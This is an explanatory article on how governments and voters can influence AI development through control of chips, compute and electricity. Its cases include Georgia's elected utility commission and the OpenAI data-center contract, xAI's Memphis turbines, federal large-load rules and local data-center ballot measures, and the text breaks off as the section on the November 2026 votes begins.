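# Public control of computing power, chip production and electricity as a means of influencing AI development

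## How computing power, chips and electricity limit AI development

The AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents depend on large amounts of computing power, or compute. Developers use compute first in a training run, a long computation that fits a model to its data, and then to run the finished model for users. Both jobs need AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as the data-center GPUs designed by the American company Nvidia. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Models have tended to improve predictably as developers use more of these operations to train them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

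Chips, the factories that make them (fabs), data centers and power lines are physical things in particular places. This makes them much easier for a government to license, own, tax, ration or refuse than an algorithm that anyone can copy. A lever is a legal power of this sort that can change how AI develops. Its potential effect depends a good deal on which part of the supply chain it applies to, because some parts have a single supplier and others have dozens.

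### From lithography machines to the grid

The tightest bottleneck in advanced chip production is at the start of the supply chain. Makers of advanced chips rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print microscopic circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), so a second supplier is unlikely to appear quickly. ASML cannot currently meet demand, and it has warned that its planned capacity would also fall short in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Those plans already included a 30 percent increase in capacity in 2027 and possibly another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter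 as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

The machines go to fabs, above all those of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung's share at 5.9 percent and that of China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. These shares cover all contract-made chips, including those made with older technology. TSMC's share has been even higher for advanced chips, at about 90 percent of the contract market in 2020 for the 10-nanometer generation and below, according to Sastry and colleagues.

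Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's market share suggests. Sastry and colleagues credit Nvidia with more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, but that figure dates from 2023 or earlier and leaves out the chips that big technology companies design for themselves. The research organization Epoch AI, in *Who owns the world's compute?*, estimates that Google holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of that comes from its own TPU chips. Amazon also designs its own chips, called Trainium. A company that designs its own chips doesn't have to rely on Nvidia, but it still needs a fab to make them.

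Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they train on and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's peak speed. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates are imprecise (DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the ranking at the top is uncertain. The rental arrangement matters more to a government than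 the ranking, because a rule that binds a few cloud companies also reaches developers that own very little hardware.

The last links in the supply chain are data centers and the grid. Epoch AI lists 96 large AI data centers with a total power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts (GW), while New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The United States has the most sites, with 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Some sites have their own gas turbines, including OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicts that the Abilene site will use more grid power over time, and therefore more Texan wind power. Almost every large site eventually connects to the grid.

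The later stages of the AI supply chain are spread across more places than the earlier ones. Most of the world's voters live far from the factories that make EUV lithography machines or the most advanced chips, but many live near power lines that data-center developers want to use.

### What one gigawatt buys

Converting electricity into training compute shows roughly what is at stake when somebody approves or refuses a large data center. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses consume part of a data center's power. Epoch AI assumes that total power at peak is 1.4 times the power used by the computing equipment for most operators, and 1.2 times for the largest cloud companies. The calculation below uses 1.4 and a data center with 1 GW of total power.

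Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power need of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU in a GB200 server at 2,090 watts, including the GPU's share of the power for processors, switches and other equipment around it. The documentation also rates the GPU at 2.53 times the speed of an H100, which performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at the 8-bit precision that most frontier training runs appear to use.

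| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power left for computing | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 | 714 MW |
| Number of chips | 714 MW ÷ 2,090 W | about 342,000 |
| Speed of one chip | 2.53 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Speed of the whole site | 342,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 90 × 86,400 | 7.8 million seconds |
| Ceiling for a 90-day run | 1.7 × 10²¹ × 7.8 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

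The last line is an upper limit because it assumes that every chip runs at its rated maximum for all 90 days. No real run reaches that, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break. Each ten percentage points of utilization adds about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even at 10 percent utilization, the run would therefore use about 13 times the 10²⁶ operations that Heim and colleagues give as an example of a legal threshold, and more than 100 times as many as GPT-4, which they place at roughly 10²⁵.

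With the 1.2 ratio of a large cloud company, the same gigawatt supports about 399,000 chips, and the ceiling rises only to 1.6 × 10²⁸. The type of chip makes a bigger difference. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, the most of any site Epoch AI knows of. But it ranks third by compute, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the Abilene site, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips deliver less compute per watt. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of GB200s delivers about 60 percent more compute than a megawatt of Trainium2. A government limit set in megawatts therefore limits AI only loosely, and it becomes looser with each generation of more efficient chips.

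Epoch AI estimates that the capital cost of a data center is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, and that about two thirds of this cost is for computing hardware. The owner can install that hardware elsewhere if plans for a site fail.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties which the other ingredients of AI mostly lack. One is that it is detectable, since a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling. Epoch AI finds such buildings by looking in satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, and then reads the permits that the operator filed with local authorities. It estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But the images reveal little about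 who is using the chips or for what. To learn that, a regulator needs the owner to report it, which raises a privacy problem.

Compute is also excludable. Whoever has the chip can stop others from using it, for instance by unplugging it, whereas a published algorithm can be copied almost for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The gigawatt calculation relies on a third property, quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody can measure a research team's talent in the same way. The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three because a regulator tracking chips has to deal with only a few companies.

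These properties may not last. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability every year, and that splitting a training run across several smaller data centers would make it harder to detect. They argue that the most capable models at any given time will still need the most compute, as long as scaling up keeps improving performance. That seems right, but it limits the approach to frontier models. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations according to Heim and colleagues, less than a hundred-thousandth of the ceiling above. A dangerous specialized model of that size would escape any rule aimed at giant training runs.

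Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute for policy:

- Visibility is knowing who is building what. Cloud companies could report very large jobs, or an international registry could track where AI chips go.
- Allocation is changing who gets compute and for which purposes. A government could subsidize research on safety or medicine, or hold a large reserve of compute and release it faster or slower to adjust the pace of AI progress.
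- Enforcement is making rules stick. A cloud company could cut off a developer who skips a required audit. More speculatively, chips could refuse to join large clusters, or could start a risky training run only after several parties had signed off on it cryptographically.

Governments already use some of these mechanisms, such as export licenses for chips, legal duties for large training runs and publicly funded supercomputers. Most of the others are untried, and the nineteen authors disagree about which mechanisms would be desirable.

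They also devote a chapter to the harm these tools could do. Monitoring computation can expose private information and trade secrets, and each new recipient of the information could leak it. Checks on access could slow a part of the economy that has grown partly because nobody needed permission to compute. The danger most relevant to public influence is concentrated power. An authority that allocates compute controls a resource that economic and political life increasingly depend on. Companies may try to capture that authority, and officials may use it against dissent. Remote off switches for chips would be a target for hackers and a temptation for governments. Shared control over training runs restrains a lone reckless developer but gives "enormous power" to every holder of a veto.

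Their safeguards include exempting small-scale and consumer computing, and reserving advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect bias for that reason. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that chip makers and the owners of big data centers already have concentrated power and do not seem to use it for political ends, "though perhaps they will in the future." Control of compute would therefore remain fairly concentrated even if governments did not intervene.

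### The argument from lost bargaining power

Much of the case for governing compute concerns safety, and a competent government could act on it without consulting anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument, which explains why a population might want its own control over compute.

Economies and states serve people for two reasons, according to Kulveit and colleagues. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people, and the researchers think this need has a large effect that goes unnoticed. States have relied on citizens for taxes, labor and military service, which gave rulers a motive to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Firms need workers, who can strike, and customers, who mostly get their money by working.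 Labor's share of US national income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come from AI profits and strikes would threaten nobody. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer people in a position to refuse an order. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and states that kept humans involved in decisions would lose ground to competitors that did not. Even if citizens kept every formal right they have today, the people in charge might have little reason to listen to them.

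The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, countries that live on oil or similar income and so depend less on taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments that need their citizens less grow more independent of them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the use of AI, concludes that legislatures should pass such taxes early, before governments lose the incentive to do so. It overstates its case by naming Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oil money there has paid for a great deal of public employment and welfare. Those citizens do have little say over their rulers, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than poverty would, since they expect that people could grow richer while losing influence.

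If AI takes over the work people do now, firms and states will need chips and electricity as they once needed labor. A population that can grant or withhold these resources would still have bargaining power.

The main objection is that people would notice what was happening and use the powers they have to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the spheres of life in which people might resist affect one another. They expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend part of the profit on shaping policy and opinion, which makes further resistance harder. Pensioners are a harder case for their argument. They do little paid work and fight in no armies, yet elected governments court them, which suggests that votes alone give people some influence. One can answer that pensioners vote in states that still depend on everybody else's labor, and that nobody has yet seen a democracy without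 that dependence. This is true, but it also means that nobody has observed the mechanism behind the prediction at full strength. The disagreement is about whether elections can hold a government to account when it no longer needs the electorate for anything else. Anyone unsure of the answer has a reason to prefer means of control that exist early, while people can still influence governments through both their votes and their labor.

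### State control and public control

Government control of chips does not by itself resolve the worry that states will need their citizens less, and it may make matters worse. State control is a government's power to decide, whether or not its population can affect the decision. Public control is state or collective control that a broad population can in practice direct or correct. A ministry that allocates computing capacity in secret exercises state control, but this is public control only to the extent that an election, a court case or a public hearing can change what the ministry does.

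The literature on compute often overlooks the difference between an authority's control over AI and the public's control over that authority. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for any body that can set norms or rules, including decision-makers at AI companies, and add only that such authorities should ideally be legitimate. Their framework covers how an authority could steer AI. Ways for a population to steer the authority come up mainly in discussions of procedural safeguards, where Heim and colleagues mention public comment on draft rules, judicial review and published reports. National labels can also cause confusion. The "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips sold to companies based in China, which Epoch AI notes does not mean that the Chinese government owns them.

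Three questions apply to any lever: what it controls (chips, fabs, land, electricity, money or the training run itself), who makes the decision, and how ordinary people can affect how it works. The steps by which they can do so are the route of public influence. This route is short in a referendum, but it can also run through a national election, a minister, an agency and a license officer, and a voter's wish can get lost at each of these stages.

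The effect of these levers on AI itself is easy to overstate. A lever can change the amount of AI development, its location, its cost or its content. If a town refuses the one-gigawatt site described above and the owner installs the 342,000 chips in another state, the refusal has changed only the location, which is called displacement. Whether the amount also changes depends on what is scarce. While ASML and the fabs cannot keep up with orders, chip output may limit the world's total computing power, and refusing a site mostly moves that power elsewhere. If sites with electricity become scarcer than chips, the same refusal would reduce the total.

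A condition that adds $1 billion to a $30 billion site raises its cost by about 3 percent, which may slow a marginal project but will hardly stop a leading developer. Unless whoever grants the power attaches conditions on its use, controlling electricity is a poor way to influence which systems developers build and under what safety conditions, because the same power can run a medical model or a weapons model.

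## Georgia's elected utility commission and the power supply

Georgia is one of about ten US states where voters elect the utility commission, the body that regulates electricity companies. In most other states, the governor or the legislature chooses the commissioners. The five members of the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) approve the prices of Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity supplier, and decide which power plants it may build at its customers' expense. Georgia is also among the busiest US markets for data centers, so its recent elections give some idea of how far voters can influence AI's power supply through a regulator that was not designed for that purpose.

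### How a regulated utility works

Georgia Power belongs to an investor-owned company, Southern Company, and has a monopoly on supplying homes in its territory, so the commission, rather than competition, has to keep household prices down. But a 1973 state law lets most new customers with a load of 900 kilowatts or more, including data centers, choose their supplier once. They can pick a customer-owned cooperative, whose prices the commission does not set, although few cooperatives could easily find enough power for the largest data centers.

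Every three years Georgia Power files a long-term resource plan, which forecasts demand and lists the plants, purchases and power lines that would meet it. The company then asks the commission to certify that the state needs particular plants. Customers start paying for a plant after a rate case, in which the commission adds up the company's yearly costs, allows it a profit on the money it has invested, and divides the total among households, small businesses and industry. Because the profit depends on the investment, the company gains from building more, and therefore from high forecasts of demand.

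A data center strains this system because one customer can need several power plants. If it closes, there may be no other customer for the power, whereas a family that moves out of a house is soon replaced by another that pays the electricity bill. In January 2025 the commission adopted special rules for large loads, defined as customers planning to use 100 megawatts (MW) or more. *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026) explains that the rules let Georgia Power demand minimum payments and longer contracts. The rules also let the commission's staff object to a contract that doesn't adequately protect existing customers.

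Georgia left the actual numbers to each contract. Several other states put them in a public tariff, a price list with conditions that apply to every customer of the same kind. In a letter to the commission, the environmental group NRDC (2026) and two allies collected examples of the main protections:

- With a minimum bill, the customer pays for a fixed share of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. The share is usually between 75 and 100 percent.
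- A minimum contract length keeps those payments coming. At least six tariffs require 15 years or more. The three groups want 20, since much of the equipment lasts 30 years or longer.
- An exit fee makes a customer who leaves early pay the remaining minimum charges, or most of them.
- Collateral is money or a bank guarantee that the utility can take if the customer fails to pay. Virginia's commission approved $1.5 million per megawatt for the utility Dominion, with up to 70 percent off for customers with good credit.

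At Virginia's rate, a customer reserving 3,210 MW would have to post $4.8 billion in collateral, or $1.4 billion with the full discount. Collateral matters because the company that signs the contract may not have the money to honor it. In Louisiana, according to NRDC, Meta secured approval for three new gas plants to supply a data center and on the same day sold 80 percent of its ownership in the project, under a deal that lets Meta leave after as little as four years.

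### How the cost of a plant reaches household bills

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that Georgia Power builds a 1,000 MW gas plant for a single data center at a cost of $2.5 billion. The company recovers that cost over the plant's 30-year life, at $83 million a year. The commission also allows it an 8 percent return on the unrecovered cost. In the first year that return is $200 million and upkeep is $17 million, so the plant costs $300 million that year, excluding fuel.

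Georgia Power projects that large customers will bring in about $950 million a year in additional revenue, which it equates to $180 a year for a typical household, WSB-TV reports. If the same ratio holds for losses, every $100 million a year in costs that a data center fails to cover would add about $1.58 a month to that household's bill.

| What the data center does | Yearly cost left to other customers | Added to a typical monthly bill |
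|---|---|---|
| Pays the full cost | $0 | $0 |
| Uses little power and pays an 80 percent minimum | $60 million | $0.95 |
| Leaves after 4 years without an exit fee | $274 million | $4.32 |
| Leaves at the end of a 15-year contract | $200 million | $3.16 |

The last two rows show the first year after the data center leaves and assume that nobody else buys the power. In the fourth row, the customer has met all its commitments, but half of the plant's cost is still unpaid. One such plant would add only a little to a household's bill, but Georgia's commission has approved nearly ten times as much capacity. If all of it cost the same and every customer left after four years, the typical bill would rise by about $43 a month. That is an extreme case, since the company could surely sell some of the power.

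Households can also bear costs while the data center is running normally. Georgia usually pools the cost of all power plants and divides it among classes of customers according to how much each class uses at monthly peaks. NRDC warns that this method could assign households roughly half the cost of new plants for OpenAI. But pooling also makes a data center share the cost of older plants, so bills could rise or fall overall. The result depends on what the new plants cost and what the data center pays, which is secret in Georgia.

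### The 2025 elections and the plants for data centers

In July 2025 Georgia Power asked the commission to certify 9,885 MW of new capacity, mostly for data centers and other large customers. According to GPB (2025), Georgia's public broadcaster, that was about 70 percent of the company's existing capacity, and the company treated the modeling behind the request as a trade secret. The commission's staff pointed out that data centers had not signed contracts for all of this power. They feared stranded assets, plants that somebody must keep paying for although nobody needs them.

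While the request was pending, Georgia held its first election for the commission in nearly five years. Commissioners must live in separate districts but are elected statewide, and a lawsuit had delayed the vote, with Black voters in Atlanta arguing unsuccessfully that this system diluted their votes. On November 4, 2025, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, each beat a Republican incumbent with more than 62 percent of the vote, according to the Courthouse News article *Democrats rebound in Georgia, flipping 2 GOP seats on utility-regulating commission* (2025).

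Electricity bills seem to have mattered more to voters than AI. The commission had approved six rate increases in three years, which together cost the average household $43 a month, according to Swartz (2026) in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*. The Washington Examiner, in *Georgia Democrats turn data center backlash into fight for utility commission control*, attributes the increases partly to demand from data centers and partly to two new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle. Georgia Power planned those reactors long before the AI boom, so part of voters' anger had nothing to do with data centers.

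The result changed little at first. Republicans still had three of the five seats, and every decision needs a majority, as AJC noted in *What Georgia Democrats PSC wins will and won't mean* (2025). The two defeated commissioners stayed in office until the end of the year. On December 19, while protesters in the room chanted "The people say nay!", the two joined a 5–0 vote to certify all 9,885 MW.

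Georgia Power had won the support of the commission's staff by agreeing to what both sides called a backstop. If revenue from data centers falls short in any year from 2029 to 2031, the company will bear the loss, and it promised to use the expected revenue to hold down household bills by $8.50 a month in those years. Georgia PSC (2025) added that if the contracts do not appear, the commission has "ample time to alter or reverse" its approval.

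### The OpenAI contract

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a $20 billion data center campus in Effingham County, near Savannah. It would draw 3,200 MW, roughly the output of three Vogtle reactors, and become the largest electricity user in Georgia. *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract* (The Current, 2026) reports that the power would arrive in phases from 2028 to 2032. Under the assumptions of the one-gigawatt calculation above, the site could run about 1.1 million Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that all of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. The $20 billion can hardly include the chips, because the site would cost $96 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt.

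Georgia Power sent the contract to the commission on July 15, and the staff had 30 days to object. On August 13 Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, told a committee that the staff would object unless the company agreed to changes. An objection would have been the first under the 2025 rules. Georgia Power obtained more time, and negotiations continued until August 26. About an hour before the new deadline, the company and the staff filed a joint statement, and the staff did not object to the contract. Commissioners of both parties praised the outcome, but they never had to vote on the contract. The next day the company's director of regulatory affairs filed the signed contract for 3,210 MW and described it as "deemed approved" (Haswell, 2026).

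He also filed it "as trade secret in its entirety." The public can't read any of its terms or those of the six earlier data-center contracts, according to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). Groups that formally take part in a case can see such material if they sign a nondisclosure agreement, but then they can't discuss it in public. Several groups challenged Georgia Power's use of the trade-secret label in 2025, but the commission let the company keep the details hidden, AJC reported in *Georgia Power can keep some financial details hidden from public, PSC rules* (2025).

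Georgia Power argues that disclosure could put it at an economic disadvantage. The argument has some merit, because developers use one utility's offer to bargain with another, and every later customer would start by demanding any discount that was published. But it is a weak reason to hide the contract length, the minimum bill and the collateral. Other states publish these terms in their tariffs, and utilities there still attract data centers.

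### What Georgia Power promised

Georgia Power says the deal will lower a typical household's bills by $180 a year from 2029. The Georgia PSC's *Joint Statement of the Georgia Public Service Commission Staff and Georgia Power* (2026) raises the earlier commitment of $8.50 a month in "downward pressure" to at least $15 for 2029 to 2031. This means the basic rate will be $15 lower than it would otherwise have been, but the bill itself can still rise, for instance because of storm damage or fuel prices, as The Current points out in *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power’s massive contract with OpenAI* (2026).

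The $15 also applies only to the extent that the commission's process approves enough contracts to use the capacity certified in December 2025, and OpenAI's contract covers about a third of that capacity. Where this condition holds, the company must include a minimum amount of data-center revenue in its next rate case, whatever the data centers actually pay, so shareholders bear the risk if revenue falls short. The joint statement doesn't cap the cost of the new plants, and the same rate case will deal with that cost too.

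Some of this will be checkable, because Georgia Power has to file the minimum revenue figure, report twice a year on its data-center customers and publish a summary of each contract. The $950 million a year is consistent with the company's claim of $2.847 billion over three years. Nobody can observe what households would have been billed without data centers, so the commission will have to estimate it in 2028, largely from the company's own data.

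A second promise concerns data centers that leave early. Georgia Power agreed not to recover the resulting shortfall from customers below 100 MW. This is stronger than anything in the original rules, and it deals with the third row of the table above. It has limits that are easy to miss:

- The protection ends when the initial term of the contract would have ended, so the fourth row of the table remains possible.
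- The statement measures the shortfall against forecast costs. If a plant goes over budget, the formula does not count the excess.
- It adds all data centers together, so a profitable customer can hide the loss from one that left.

Either side can also ask to revise the agreement if the law changes. Liz Coyle, who directs the consumer group Georgia Watch, told AJC that the letter was "full of 'ifs'," and that seems fair. Still, the company offered these terms only after the staff threatened to object. At the time, two Democratic commissioners were asking hard questions and an election was three months away. It's unclear which of these mattered most.

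### What the new majority can and cannot do

On November 3, 2026, voters reelected Hubbard and elected another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, giving the party three of the five seats from January 2027. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races. According to Swartz, over $3 million of that came from pro-industry groups supporting Edwards's opponent.

News reports disagree about how long Republicans had controlled the commission. Swartz writes "more than 20 years," while Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026) gives 30. Swartz is right, because Democrats held a majority for six months in 2002. In June of that year the governor appointed a Democrat, Earleen Sizemore, to replace a commissioner who had died, and AccessWDUN reported at the time that this turned a 3–2 Republican majority into a 3–2 Democratic one. Her term ended that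 December. Doug Everett, a Republican, won a seat in the November 2002 election (*Meet your public service commission*) and joined two Republicans already in office, giving the party a majority from January 2003. Republicans will therefore have held it for 24 years.

The new majority has several powers that affect data centers. It can revisit the 9,885 MW, at least where no customer has signed up, but each new contract makes that harder to justify. It will decide the 2028 rate case and the next resource plan. It could replace secret individual contracts with a public tariff, or adopt NRDC's proposal that commissioners vote on every contract above a certain size, such as 500 MW. It could also reject trade-secret claims that the old majority accepted, although Georgia Power might then go to court. According to Fortune, one of Hubbard's first priorities is a series of hearings on why bills are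 high.

Past decisions will be harder to undo, particularly those on Plant Vogtle, as one commissioner acknowledged after the election (95.5 WSB, *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills*, 2026). The US Supreme Court has held since the 1890s that regulators must let utilities earn a fair return, so a commission would find it hard to refuse payment for a plant that it had approved and the company had built with reasonable care.

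The commission has even less influence over AI itself. It does not approve the construction, location or operation of data centers. Local governments mostly decide those matters, and in some places voters decide them by referendum. The commission also cannot decide what the chips compute. Utility law generally requires commissions to treat customers with similar electricity use equally, so a commission that charged more for training a weapons model than a medical one would probably lose in court.

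Stricter payment terms wouldn't slow AI development much either. Even if a one-gigawatt data center had to pay for the whole $2.5 billion plant in the example above, its cost would rise by only about 8 percent. To reduce the amount of computing in Georgia, the commission would have to certify less capacity, which would be more like the grid rationing in Ireland and Singapore. The Democrats' stated priorities are affordability, clean energy and closer scrutiny of Georgia Power, none of which requires fewer data centers if the data centers pay for the capacity they need.

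### Public ownership and on-site turbines in Memphis

Public ownership does not necessarily give people more influence over a power company. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, generates electricity for Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states and sells most of it to local utilities. Its own board sets its rates, rather than a state commission. The president nominates the board's members, up to nine in total, and the Senate confirms them.

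In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis. The main power generator there is the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and the city's own utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, delivers the power. TVA's board must approve supply to any customer above 100 MW, and it approved 150 MW for xAI in November 2024. Although both utilities are public, Memphis residents who objected had no direct vote on the board members who approved the supply. They could influence the board's membership only through the elected president, who nominates its members, and the Senate, which confirms them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed several members, which left the board without a quorum for months.

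TVA is therefore a case of state control with rather weak public control. Georgians elect the regulator of their private utility, so they have a more direct say over it than Tennesseans have over TVA. Public ownership would allow Congress to write conditions for AI customers into the law that governs TVA, an option Georgia lacks. But people in Memphis would have no more say over those conditions than people in Oregon.

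xAI also did not wait for the grid. It brought in gas turbines on trailers and started computing while TVA's decision was still pending. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines at the site, at a time when xAI had no air permit for them. The company argued that temporary machines didn't need one. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

On-site generation lets a developer avoid most of the process that applies in Georgia. The developer leases turbines, connects them to a gas pipeline and wires them directly to its own servers, which engineers call generating "behind the meter." It buys little or nothing from the utility, so a utility commission has no new plant to certify and its staff have no large-load contract to review. The agency that issues air permits makes the main decision instead. Residents can usually comment on a draft permit,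 but the agency judges emissions and has no authority over electricity prices. Neither the agency nor a utility commission has a say over what the chips compute.

Generating power on site has drawbacks for developers. Manufacturers have long waiting lists for turbines, small turbines burn more gas for each unit of electricity, and a site without a grid connection needs spare machines in case one fails. Many developers therefore use turbines only until the grid connection is ready. Turbines still weaken a commission's bargaining position, because a developer facing strict terms can threaten to generate its own power. Households might not mind, since they can't be billed for a plant that the developer owns, but people who live next to the turbines have more reason to object.

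### Federal rules for connecting large loads

The federal government can also take authority from a state commission, which is called preemption. The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) control over interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, and leaves retail sales and power plants mainly to the states. The president appoints FERC's members with Senate consent. A data center that connects directly to high-voltage lines falls near the boundary between federal and state authority, because it is a retail customer using the transmission system.

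In October 2025 the US Department of Energy told FERC to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large loads (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). Such rules could have given FERC control over much of what states and their utilities had been doing. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of public comments, and on June 18, 2026 it took the smaller step of sending separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which coordinate power lines and markets across large parts of the country.

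FERC gave each operator 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose new ones. The operators had to address faster studies of new connections, protection of other customers from shifted costs, and sites with their own generation. FERC also asked for a way to study power plants together with the large loads they serve, and for services suited to customers that can reduce their use. OpenAI's Savannah project would be such a customer, because the company has offered to give up as much as 1,000 MW at peak times, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

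The June orders did not themselves change any tariff or prescribe particular rules (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, wanted to cut power to large loads that had not arranged matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. In November grid operators filed their proposed reforms for connecting large loads. PJM now wants to study new power plants and new large loads in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid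 operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

None of this has displaced Georgia's commission so far. Georgia Power does not belong to a regional grid operator, so the June orders don't apply to it. The law firm McGuireWoods notes, however, that FERC has kept its original proceeding open and has not ruled out nationwide rules that would include areas without a regional operator. Such rules could decide how a data center connects to Georgia Power's transmission lines and who pays for upgrades. The commission would probably still certify power plants and set household rates. Federal rules would be more likely to affect its large-load rules, because Georgia's minimum bills are meant to recover the cost of transmission as well as generation.

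## Votes and moratoriums on data centers in the United States

A utility commission can set the terms on which a data center gets electricity, but a town or county usually decides whether anyone may build one there. On November 3, 2026, dozens of communities voted on data centers, and nearly all chose to restrict them. New York's governor had paused state permits for the largest sites that July, and two members of Congress want to halt construction nationwide.

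### The legal tools

American towns and counties divide their land into zones and list the uses each zone allows. A developer who buys farmland for a data center therefore has to ask the local council or county board to rezone it, which votes after a public hearing. Where the zone already allows industry, the developer may need little more than a building permit. Some zoning codes also require a conditional use permit, which lets officials impose limits on noise, water use or building height.

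In many states, residents can force a referendum on a rezoning by collecting enough signatures, usually within a few weeks. Courts generally allow referendums on new rules, such as a rezoning, but not on permits that apply existing rules. Residents may therefore be unable to force a vote on a data center if the site is already zoned for industry.

A city charter works like a constitution for the city. Ohio lets cities and villages adopt one, and residents can propose amendments by petition. A charter amendment gives opponents of data centers more security than an ordinary zoning rule because the council can't repeal it without another public vote.

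Some communities ban all data centers, while others set a cap in megawatts. The caps are low for the industry and keep out huge campuses and their power lines, but a developer could still train a large model at a site that complies. Under the assumptions of the one-gigawatt calculation above, a site capped at 25 MW could hold about 8,500 Blackwell GPUs. If those chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed for 90 days, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, several times as many as GPT-4's training took.

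The last tool is a moratorium, a temporary halt to permits or construction. It gives officials time to write rules and stops developers from rushing in applications before those rules take effect. Courts tolerate moratoriums that serve these purposes, but a freeze without a plan would be harder to defend. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

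### The local votes of November 3, 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois had seven. The other eight states were California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

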